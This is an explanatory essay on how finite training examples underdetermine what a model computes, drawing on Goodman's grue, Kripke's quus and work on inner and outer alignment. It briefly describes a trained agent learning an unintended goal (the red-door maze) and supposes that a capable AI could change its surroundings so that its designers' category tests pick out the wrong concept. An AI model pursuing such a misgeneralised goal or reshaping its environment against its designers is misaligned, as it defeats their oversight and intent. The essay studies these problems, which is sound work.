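# Grue, rule-following and underdetermination: can finite training examples fix what a model should compute?

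## What a training set says and what it leaves open

Machine learning derives a function from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The examples are finite, but the function must also give answers for inputs outside them. For any finite set of examples, many functions match all the examples but differ on other inputs, so the examples alone do not determine which function a computer ends up computing.

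Philosophers call this underdetermination, when the evidence is consistent with two or more incompatible hypotheses. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to raise a version of the problem about prediction. W. V. O. Quine raised versions about scientific theory and about translating an unknown language. Saul Kripke, reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". The problem also matters in practice for AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to do what people want, because developers convey much of what they want through examples, ratings and rewards.

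A training set is a finite list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x_i$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y_i$ is the output the designers want for it. A loss function $\ell$ scores a single answer, with low scores for good ones, and the training loss of a function $f$ is its average score on the list:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Training is a search for a function with a low value of $L$. For a neural network, the search repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, in directions that lower the loss. The trained model is a function that returns an output for every possible input. But $L$ depends on $f$ only at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so changing $f$ at every other input would not change the training loss.

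Large language models fit this pattern with some adjustments. In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the target is whatever comes next. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, often of questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning replaces the target output with a reward for how well the model does on a task. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats all three as the problem of minimizing an expected loss over some distribution of examples.

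A small case shows the gap. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, take three points, (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11), and ask for the value at 0. The straight line $f(x) = x$ passes through all three and gives 0. So does every curve of the form

$$g_c(x) = x + c\,(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

pass through them, because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. (Ebtekar and colleagues work in clock arithmetic with 19 numbers, where the curve with $c = 1$ gives 9 at 0.) On ordinary numbers $c$ can take any value, so there are infinitely many such curves, and since $g_c(0) = -352c$, one of them hits any value at 0 that anyone cares to name.

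The intended function is the mapping the designers want on all inputs, including those never shown in training. A rival function agrees with it on every training example but differs on at least one other input. If whoever wrote out the three points meant the line, every curve with $c \neq 0$ is a rival.

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. The usual check is to hold some examples back and test the model on them. This catches a rival only if the held-back examples fall where the rival differs noticeably. Take $c = 0.01$:

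| Input | Straight line | Curve with $c = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 or 11 (training) | 4, 8 or 11 | 4, 8 or 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.88 |
| 20 | 20 | 37.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 7,960.48 |

Between 4 and 11 the curve stays within about 0.21 of the line, so it would probably pass a slightly noisy test in that range, but at 100 it is very far from the line. A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of input used in training and those the model is given later. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector whose training photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may be relying on the grass. If so, it can fail on a cow standing on sand, and testing it on more photographs of cows in grassy fields would not reveal the problem.

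Learning theory provides guarantees for unseen inputs, but they are easy to read too much into. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, the standard guarantees relate performance on sampled examples to expected performance under the same loss and distribution. They do not cover a change of distribution, or a loss that misses part of what the designers care about.

### What breaks the tie

Nearly everyone picks the line. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the size of a function's family does little to justify this choice, although the obvious justification is that the line is simpler, or that it comes from a small family and so is less likely to have fitted the points by luck. Lines have the form $a_1x + a_0$, with two adjustable numbers. In their clock arithmetic, the cubic belongs to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which also has two adjustable numbers and exactly as many members. Each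 family does badly if the true function is the one from the other family. The cubic family looks rigged, and they admit that they built it after looking at the points. But judging that family to be rigged, and the family of lines not to be, already requires a preference among functions that does not come from the three points.

Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the instances (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey). Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) distinguish several senses of "bias" that discussions of AI mix up, including unequal treatment of groups and systematic error. They accept the argument that a learner with no bias could infer nothing beyond its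 training data.

One way to write an inductive bias down is as a prior, the probability given to each hypothesis before the examples are seen. Bayes' rule then says how the examples should change those probabilities. For two functions $f$ and $g$ that both fit the data $D$ exactly, and assuming noise-free examples, it gives

$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

The training data eliminate the functions that do not fit them, but the relative odds of the remaining functions stay as the prior set them. Making the prior uniform over all functions does not help, because it leaves the learner guessing at chance on every unseen input.

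People do something like getting their bias from experience with earlier problems, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner doing this would still need a prior bias to generalize from those problems to the next one. Each past problem counts as one example and the next problem as the unseen input, so the original argument applies again. They make the same argument about evolution, using a toy model in which creatures survive by giving the right outputs at 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, the survivors beat chance only if the starting population already favored some functions over others.

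The bias that works is usually called a simplicity bias, which means that it favours functions with short descriptions. How short a function's description is depends on the way of describing functions, and one can choose that freely. Given any prior $P$, one can build a code in which $f$ has a description of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so the functions that $P$ favours get the short descriptions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise allows that any restriction or preference could in principle count as some kind of simplicity bias. The claim that the network is biased towards simple functions is therefore close to empty until somebody specifies how functions are to be described.

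Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that gives more weight to shorter programs. In their version, a program's length depends on what information the learner already has, and they consider this approach the only known answer to the regress. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues instead that identifying a particular simplicity bias can only begin to explain why learning succeeds, because we must still explain why that bias suits the world. Both sides agree that a useful learner needs a bias from outside its data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that in modern networks this bias is largely implicit, meaning that nobody designed the algorithms to have it.

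### Three different questions

Discussions that cite Goodman, Kripke and Quine together often run together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

*Which continuation should a learner expect?* A learner who has seen the three points must predict the value at 0, and the problem is to explain why 0 is a better prediction than 9. Goodman's riddle is also about which predictions are reasonable.

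*What makes it true that somebody meant one rule rather than another?* Suppose a person writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is not (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about the writer makes the rule "add 2" rather than some other rule that fits the same five numbers. The sceptic grants the writer a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. The worry is that there may be no such fact, whereas ordinary scepticism about knowledge concerns facts that may be out of reach. Paul Boghossian and many others read the challenge this way, though Hannah Ginsborg defends a reading on which it is about knowledge.

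The line can be a sensible guess from the three points without being the function that the person who wrote them had in mind. If that person meant the cubic, a stranger who guessed the line guessed reasonably but was wrong. The person may also have jotted down the points with no rule in mind, and then there would be no intended function for the line to match.

Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could decide between the hypotheses, and permanent if they agree on all possible evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a transient example in which someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and so on. Looking in the bag would settle it. Descartes's all-powerful deceiver is meant to be a permanent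 case, because every sensory experience would be the same with or without the demon. Some of Quine's arguments also aim to show permanent underdetermination.

A rival function is by definition the transient kind, because it differs from the intended function at some input, and one more training example at that input would rule it out. Other rivals would remain, and if there are infinitely many inputs, no finite list of examples could rule them all out. The entry reports a complaint by the philosopher Larry Laudan that radical conclusions about science often rest on showing a weak form of underdetermination and then reasoning from a strong one. It is easy to make the same mistake about machine learning by showing that many functions fit a dataset and then concluding that no data could tell them apart. The first claim is true and easy to establish, but it gives no support to the second, which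 is much stronger.

### Outer and inner alignment

The designers of an AI system specify an objective as a loss or reward function. Outer alignment is the match between that objective and what people want, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained model pursues. Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which applied "inner alignment" to a fairly specific case, a model that itself searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Many people now use the term more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", and describes alignment in general as an open scientific problem.

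Averaging the loss over all cases can obscure an outer failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider a driving model whose objective is to imitate human drivers. Model A is slightly better than model B at predicting how humans drift about on wide roads, but much worse at predicting what they do when a rare hazard appears. Because hazards are rare, A can have the lower total loss while being catastrophically worse at driving safely, which is what people wanted.

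Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with an imagined agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or simply fail. The thought experiment is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model trained on a correct objective can score perfectly in training and still have learned a different goal. Inner misalignment therefore looks a lot like learning a rival function that fits the same training examples, with practical consequences when the two functions call for different actions.

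The gap matters for alignment because most current methods work by shaping the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about methods including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human ratings. It also argues that a learner can prefer a simpler solution to one that fits the data better. Given $n$ examples, an idealized Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lowest value of roughly $n\ell + \lambda \log n$, where $\ell$ is now the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. In an invented example, a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 5. The learner favors the crude solution as long as $n / \log n$ is below 500, or up to about 4,200 examples. Real networks are not Bayesian learners. Some of the evidence that their training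 behaves similarly comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on a simple regression task, so how far the result carries over is uncertain.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own loss, data and passing mark, and testing the model on requirements held back from training. This should remove many rivals. But the requirements are still a finite sample, and they don't settle how to choose requirements that capture what people intend or when success will extend to unsampled ones.

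Something other than the examples must therefore determine which function a trained model computes. Candidates include the architecture, the search procedure and the effects of earlier training on the weights. This leaves open whether any of these favours the function the designers meant, and what makes it true that they meant that function rather than another.

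## Goodman's emeralds and the predicate "grue"

Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. Most people would take this as evidence that the next one will be green too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which grew out of his 1953 London lectures, Goodman (1983) showed that the same emeralds seem to support a conflicting prediction equally well.

An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. "Bleen" has the same definition with the two colours swapped.

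| | Green stone | Blue stone |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before $t$ | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before $t$ | bleen | grue |

An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue under Goodman's definition, though some retellings have the stones turn from green to blue at $t$. A blue emerald dug up after $t$ is grue even if it has always been blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before $t$, so every one of them is also grue. Suppose we predict that whatever has held of all the examined cases will hold of the next one. Applied to "green", this rule predicts that the first new emerald examined after $t$ will be green, but applied to "grue", it predicts that the same emerald will be grue, which means blue because nobody examined it before $t$. "All emeralds are grue" is a rival function in the sense of the opening section. It takes a stone and the date of its first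 examination, and it returns the same colour as "all emeralds are green" on every example anyone has.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to be like the past, and concluded that the expectation rests only on habit. Goodman thought it pointless to demand a guarantee. He compared induction to deduction, where people accept rules because they fit the inferences they are willing to make, and accept inferences because they fit the rules. He thought the remaining task was to state the rules of induction, and he found Hume's account too vague, because some regularities produce expectations and others don't. For example, everything Goodman's audience had heard him say came before the last sentence of his lecture, but this gave them no reason to think that everything they would ever hear him say would come before it. "Regularities are where you find them,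 and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. Adding that nature is uniform doesn't help, because a world where all emeralds are grue is also uniform with respect to grue.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" presumably isn't. The new riddle is to explain the difference.

### Does it matter that grue mentions a date?

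Most people first notice that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But a rule against predicates with dates in their definitions excludes different predicates depending on which language one starts from. Goodman imagined people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words. They would define our "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", and could object that *our* word mentions a date. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, notes that nobody disputes that this definition of "green" is accurate.

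In 1968, Richard Swinburne proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a predicate is defined. He called a predicate qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing how the thing is related to any particular time, place, object or event. "Green" is qualitative in this sense because one can see that a stone is green without knowing the date. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that many useful inductions use predicates that fail this test. For example, one can sensibly estimate from a random sample what share of a group comes from France, although "comes from France" refers to a particular place.

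They also show how to build a bad predicate that passes. They describe each of 1,000 green emeralds so precisely that no other stone fits the description, then define a predicate that applies to a stone if it fits one of the 1,000 descriptions or is blue. The predicate mentions no time or place, and all 1,000 emeralds satisfy it. Outside the sample, only blue stones satisfy it, so projecting it predicts that the remaining emeralds are blue. A machine learning model that stored its training examples and gave arbitrary outputs for all other inputs would be doing much the same thing.

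### The two-emerald calculation

Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, reduces the problem to two stones, the first examined before $t$ and the second after it. Each is green (G) or blue (B), so there are four possible sequences: GG, GB, BG and BB. Once the first stone turns out green, the probability that the second is green is

$$P(\text{second green} \mid \text{first green}) = \frac{P(GG)}{P(GG) + P(GB)}$$

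Everything on the right-hand side is part of the prior. As with any uniform prior, giving all four sequences 1/4 leaves the answer at 1/2, where it was before anyone looked. (The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning rests on the same idea.)

A learner who doesn't know how many of the two stones are green might assign probability 1/3 to each possible number (zero, one or two), splitting the 1/3 for one green stone equally between GB and BG. A grue speaker who doesn't know how many are grue would likewise assign 1/3 to each possible number of grue stones.

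| Sequence | In grue and bleen | Prior by number of green stones | Prior by number of grue stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | grue, bleen | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | grue, grue | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | bleen, bleen | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | bleen, grue | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of a second green stone after a first | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For the green speaker, one green emerald raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3. For the grue speaker, it lowers that chance from 1/2 to 1/3, because the first stone was grue and this raises the chance that the second is grue to 2/3. Both learners saw the same stone and used Bayes' rule correctly. Neither initially favoured a colour, since both gave each stone an even chance of being green. Their priors differ only in which pairs of stones count as "the same again".

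Exchangeability requires that the order in which the stones appear make no difference to a sequence's probability. It gives no neutral reason to prefer the green speaker's prior, because which prior it rules out depends on whether the stones are classed as green and blue or as grue and bleen. If they are classed as green and blue, both priors meet the requirement with two stones. With three, the grue speaker's prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although both contain one green stone and two blue ones, so exchangeability rules it out. But the grue speaker can insist that the order of *grue and bleen* stones should make no difference, and this version rules out the green speaker's prior.

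Neth sees a possible way to break the tie. If someone draws emeralds at random, and their colours don't depend on when anyone looks at them, then the order of the colours shouldn't matter. This seems right, but it is a claim about emeralds and how people collect them, and it doesn't follow from the probability calculus. Also, a learner who assumes exchangeability, and so ignores order, will never learn that green and blue strictly alternate, however long the pattern continues.

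### Simpler in which language?

*Occam's razor* is the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes it as learning theory's own answer to Goodman. If simplicity is measured by length, the razor selects "All emeralds are green" when we speak in terms of green and blue, because the alternative needs an extra clause about a date. For people who speak in terms of grue and bleen, the green hypothesis is the one that needs the extra clause.

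Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the grue speaker's language to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function $F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$. A sensible programmer would define multiplication from $F$ once and never think about $F$ again. Aaronson grants that why multiplication and green suit the world better than $F$ and grue is a real question, but he thinks it is about the world and doesn't expect an analysis of language to settle it.

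He does think that computer science limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let $K_P(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program in language $P$ that outputs $x$. If $P$ and $Q$ are both universal, meaning that each can express any computation, then there is a constant $c_{PQ}$ such that

$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c_{PQ} \quad \text{for every } x$$

The constant $c_{PQ}$ is the length of a program, written in one language, that runs programs written in the other. Solomonoff induction gives a program of $k$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-k}$, so changing the universal machine changes the weight of any hypothesis by at most a factor of about $2^{c_{PQ}}$. A fixed constant matters less as learning problems get larger, which is why Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect".

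However, the constant can determine which of two particular hypotheses a learner favours. Suppose, for illustration, that the green hypothesis needs 20 bits in one language and the grue hypothesis needs 50. A learner who uses that language favours green by $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. In a language with the two lengths swapped, the learner favours grue by the same ratio. A constant of 30 bits is enough to allow this reversal, and no emerald examined before $t$ changes either ratio.

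In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) encounters the same limit in a theory that uses this kind of probability. One of his theorems, about regularities in an observer's data, roughly implies that a test that has kept returning "yes" will probably continue to. Suppose one test checks whether the latest bit is 1, and a second agrees with it up to some enormous length $N$ and gives the opposite answer from then on. After a run of 1s shorter than $N$, the theorem seems to support both tests, though they can't both return "yes" after $N$. Müller responds that the theorem applies only once the run is long enough. This removes the contradiction, but someone who has to bet before $N$ can't use the theorem to decide.

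Aaronson makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, because description lengths can then differ exponentially. To someone who didn't know differential equations, Newton's mechanics would look as clumsy as a table of epicycles. This exception may be the more important case for neural networks, because an architecture can make some functions easy to represent and others very hard.

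### Habit, evolution and natural properties

Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used words in the past. A hypothesis is supported if it has positive cases, violated if it has negative ones, and exhausted if no cases remain to be checked. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Because they conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A predicate becomes entrenched as people use it to make predictions, and people had been using "green" this way long before Goodman invented "grue".

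It is unclear how to measure entrenchment. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, asks whether an experiment he can repeat at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He also points out that an old theory patched with many exceptions would be better entrenched than a simple new theory that fits the data, but scientists don't choose theories that way. Entrenchment may also be an accident of history. A community that had always said "grue" would have as good grounds for expecting a blue emerald as we have for expecting a green one. Goodman could accept this, since he had given up on guarantees, but that doesn't help much in deciding which community's prediction to bet on.

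Quine appealed to an innate sense of similarity that is older than language. In a 1969 essay he observed that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. It must find some things more alike than others before it learns anything, or it could never form a habit. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains how Quine tied this sense to evolution. Green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust the kinds that strike us as natural. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace these kinds with better ones.

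Ebtekar and colleagues' objection about evolution applies here too. All of our evolution happened before $t$, so a creature that sorted things by grueness would have survived just as well. One can reply that such a creature would need a clock in its visual system, which natural selection would not have favored. That is probably correct, but it is a conclusion from biology, which relies on past observations just as the prediction about emeralds does.

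David Lewis located the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. He held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone calls them, and that things that share a natural property really resemble each other. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out the matching rule for induction, which is to generalize only over properties that are natural in a sense like this. This breaks Goodman's symmetry, because a grue speaker who thinks that grue is the natural property is mistaken. But it doesn't explain how a green speaker or a grue speaker could find out before $t$ which of them is mistaken.

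Naturalness also seems to be the wrong test for excluding predicates like "grue". Scorzato doubts that anyone could say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts without appealing to the success of theories that use it. He adds that an absurd theory can use only natural properties if it states a crude law and a long list of exceptions. Thorn and Schurz find that induction can work well with quite artificial properties, and that natural ones have an advantage mainly when the sample is small.

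### What if nobody had looked?

In 1975, Frank Jackson proposed that we may project "green" from examined emeralds to unexamined ones, but not "grue", because an examined emerald's being grue depends on its having been examined. If nobody had examined a green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, since an unexamined emerald has to be blue to be grue.

Critics reply that the situation is again symmetrical, because a grue speaker can maintain that the emerald would still have been grue if nobody had looked, and so would have been blue. Warren thinks this could mean two things. If the grue speaker uses "would" as we do, they are claiming that the colours of stones depend on whether people examine them. This is a disagreement about physics, and our general theory of the world gives us good reasons to reject the claim. Alternatively, the grue speaker may agree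 with us about the physics but have a strange standard for which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one. Warren thinks the speaker then means something different by "would", so there is no real disagreement.

Thorn and Schurz develop a related idea as a condition on sampling. In a simulation, they drew 100 objects at random from 10,000 and compared a property's share in the sample with its share in the whole population, with a million runs for each possible population share. For an ordinary property, the average gap stayed below 0.04. They then tried a grue-like property, which an object has if it is green and in the sample, or not green and outside it. When all 10,000 objects are green, all 100 in the sample have this property and none of the others do, so its share is 100% in the sample but 1% in the population.

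Thorn and Schurz admit that they could have programmed the simulation to fix the grue-like property in advance and let greenness depend on the sample. They say this would not fit real emeralds, because being green is intrinsic to the stone. Their result applies only if we assume that the emeralds examined before $t$ are close to a random sample of all emeralds, and that examining them doesn't change them. Someone who accepts both assumptions has more or less rejected the grue hypothesis already. Thorn and Schurz base the assumptions on common sense and existing science, and say they are not trying to answer a sceptic about induction. Machine learning researchers make a similar assumption when they treat training examples and later inputs as draws from one distribution.

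### Can an instrument measure grue?

Scorzato claims to have solved the riddle by combining simplicity with measurement. He starts from a trick that generalizes grue: one can gather all the assumptions of any theory into a single symbol $\Xi$ and write the theory as $\Xi = 0$. Every theory is then equally short, so a definition of simplicity that permits this is useless.

To block the trick, Scorzato requires every direct measurement to give a central value with a convex range of error around it, which for a single quantity means a range without gaps. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone observes an emerald's colour very close to $t$ and times the observation with a slightly inaccurate clock. The result is one region in terms of colour and time (green, at about $t$), but it splits into two in terms of grue and bleen,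 because the stone is grue if the moment was just before $t$ and bleen if it was just after. Scorzato concludes that nobody measures grue directly. A theory of grue emeralds has to take colour and time as its measured quantities and then define grue from them, which makes it longer. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and predict the same measurements with the same precision.

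Someone might object that a device could detect grue directly. Scorzato replies that such a device would either have larger errors than ordinary instruments, which would make the grue theory less accurate, or detect a new physical quantity, which the theory would have to add to its assumptions.

This partly escapes the dependence on language, because renaming a quantity doesn't change what an instrument can detect. A speaker can't make grue measurable just by having a word for it. But Scorzato lets the choice of direct measurements vary between theories, and calls the line between direct and derived ones "largely conventional". It is also unclear why a language couldn't have a short basic word for a complicated *relation* between colour and time. The grue law would then be short again, without anyone having to claim that they measure grue directly.

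Scorzato's reply about the grue detector also relies on the known laws of electrodynamics. Those laws have rivals that agree with every observation before $t$, so we again have to ask which laws to project. Scorzato wouldn't regard this as a failure, because he wants to describe how scientists choose theories and doesn't claim that their choices will turn out to be right.

### Predicates that only machines project

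Buckner applies the riddle to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network misclassify them. In one well-known case, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers had mostly assumed that networks make these mistakes because they have fitted random noise in their training images.

Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that this was at least partly wrong. Networks they trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary images. When they trained networks on images without the features that make networks vulnerable, those networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. So these "non-robust" features, which people can't recognize, carry information about what is in a photograph. Several groups then published comments and rebuttals in the journal *Distill*. According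 to Buckner, even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. One contributor, Gabriel Goh, distinguished two kinds of non-robust feature. Some are individually useless but combine into a useful, robust feature. Others mix a useful, robust feature with a useless one, and a scientist could replace this second kind with something better.

Buckner thinks non-robust features resemble predicates that predict successfully even though people don't project them. Quine gave us a reason to start from our own sense of similarity, but no reason to think that other ways of sorting things must fail. The parallel with grue is imperfect, because no observation before $t$ separates green from grue, whereas anyone can make an image today on which people and a network disagree. Tests on held-out photographs have also shown that the network's features predict well, and no test has shown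 this for grue. Non-robust features still cast doubt on the assumption that the projectible predicates are the ones that look natural to us.

Predictive success doesn't show that a feature is a real property of the thing in the picture. Buckner compares such features to lens flare, which is good evidence of where the light source was but is partly produced by the lens. He suggests checking whether networks with different designs find the same feature, and whether changing the feature in the world has the expected effects. For designers who want a network to sort pictures as people do, non-robust features pose the same problem as the grass in the cow photographs.

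Grue also comes up in discussions of how to give an AI goals. Green seems more natural than grue partly because we can learn a stone's colour without knowing the time, and the time without looking at the stone. Designers might use this kind of independence to choose the categories in which they state a goal. But the independence depends on the surroundings, and a sufficiently capable AI could change them, for example by leaving people with instruments that show only whether a thing is grue. A test for natural categories that picked out green when the designers ran it might then pick out grue.

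## Kripke's plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used a construction similar to Goodman's emerald example, but to ask about meaning rather than prediction. He presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and admitted that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his wording.

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should have answered 5. According to the sceptic, what she meant by "plus" in the past was a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

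$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum Jones has done fits addition and a rival function, quus, equally well. Her past sums correspond to a model's training examples.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this makes 125 correct in the arithmetical sense. Whether 125 is also the correct answer to the question "What is 68 plus 57?" depends on what "plus" means, and the sceptic's challenge is about that meaning. Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and Kripke asks what that fact is.

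### Why this is not a question about knowledge

Kripke says that even an omniscient God would find nothing about Jones that settles the matter, and that bringing in God is just a vivid way of denying that there is anything to find. Miller (2024), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, restates the argument without mentioning knowledge at all:

1. If Jones means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her behavioural dispositions or her social history makes this so.
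2. No fact of these kinds makes it so.
3. Therefore Jones does not mean addition by "+".

The sceptic begins by questioning what Jones meant in the past, because it would be awkward to hold a conversation while denying that its words have meanings. But if no fact made "plus" mean addition yesterday, no fact makes it mean addition today. The argument also applies to other words. For example, Jones's past use of "green" is consistent with his having meant grue.

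On Hannah Ginsborg's rival reading, the argument is that Jones can't justify the claim that she meant addition, so she doesn't know how she ought to use "plus" now. Since nobody can mean something by a word without knowing how they ought to use it, it follows that Jones means nothing by "plus". Ginsborg and Miller agree that the argument ends with this conclusion but disagree about how it gets there.

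Kripke sets two conditions for an answer. It must cite a fact that singles out addition rather than quus, and that fact must show why Jones *should* answer 125, as opposed to why she will. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates obligations, but hardly anyone denies the weaker point that if "blue" means blue, then calling a ripe tomato blue is incorrect.

### The candidate facts

Jones's past use of "plus" doesn't settle whether he meant plus or quus, because Kripke's example sets the threshold above every number Jones has added. If Jones had done more sums, the sceptic would have picked a higher threshold.

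**Instructions** look more promising, since Jones presumably learned a general procedure and not a list of answers. She might say that to add $x$ and $y$, you count out $x$ marbles in one heap and $y$ in another, push the heaps together and count all the marbles. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the same answer as counting it, unless someone made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, quounting gives 5. If Jones explains what she meant by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret that explanation too.

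This regress comes from sections 185 to 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" reaches 1000 and continues 1004, 1008, 1012. Repeating the instruction doesn't help, because he sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. In section 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action fits the rule under some interpretation and breaks it under another, which leaves no difference between following a rule and breaking it. Mental pictures don't stop the regress either. Someone who pictures a green patch when they hear "green" still has to apply the picture to new things, and they could apply it to grue ones.

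A thing can have a disposition it never shows. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Similarly, Jones may have been disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 long before anyone asked. If so, the original quus doesn't fit her dispositions. But the sceptic can define a new function that differs from addition only for numbers so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to add those numbers, so all her dispositions fit the new function too.

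Jones might say that she would give the sum if she had a long enough life and a big enough brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do with a brain full of extra matter. She might go insane, or start to follow a rule like quus. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intentions for these huge numbers, we assume the intention the sceptic is asking about.

People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so gives 28 for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and we can't say, as we would like to, that he means addition and gets it wrong. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the dispositional account came down to one complaint, that a disposition concerns what someone will answer, whereas the sceptic asked what they should answer.

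Kripke thinks we misunderstand the problem if we choose addition because it seems **simpler**. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact here. In Goodman's case there is one, since the next emerald will have a colour. The philosopher Crispin Wright adds that people don't find out what they mean by looking for the simplest theory of their own past behaviour, and can usually just say what they mean.

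The last resort is to say that meaning addition is **a primitive state**, a mental state of its own kind that nobody can explain in terms of anything else. Kripke admits that this may be impossible to refute but calls it desperate. The state would have to exist in a finite mind and yet settle the answers to infinitely many sums, and Jones would have to be directly aware of it even though it has no particular feel. This objection is probably the weakest part of Kripke's case because, as Paul Boghossian points out, he needs an argument that such states are too strange to exist and doesn't supply one. Someone who accepts primitive states can answer the sceptic but can't say much about how anyone comes to be in one.

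### The community's answer, and whether it is Wittgenstein's

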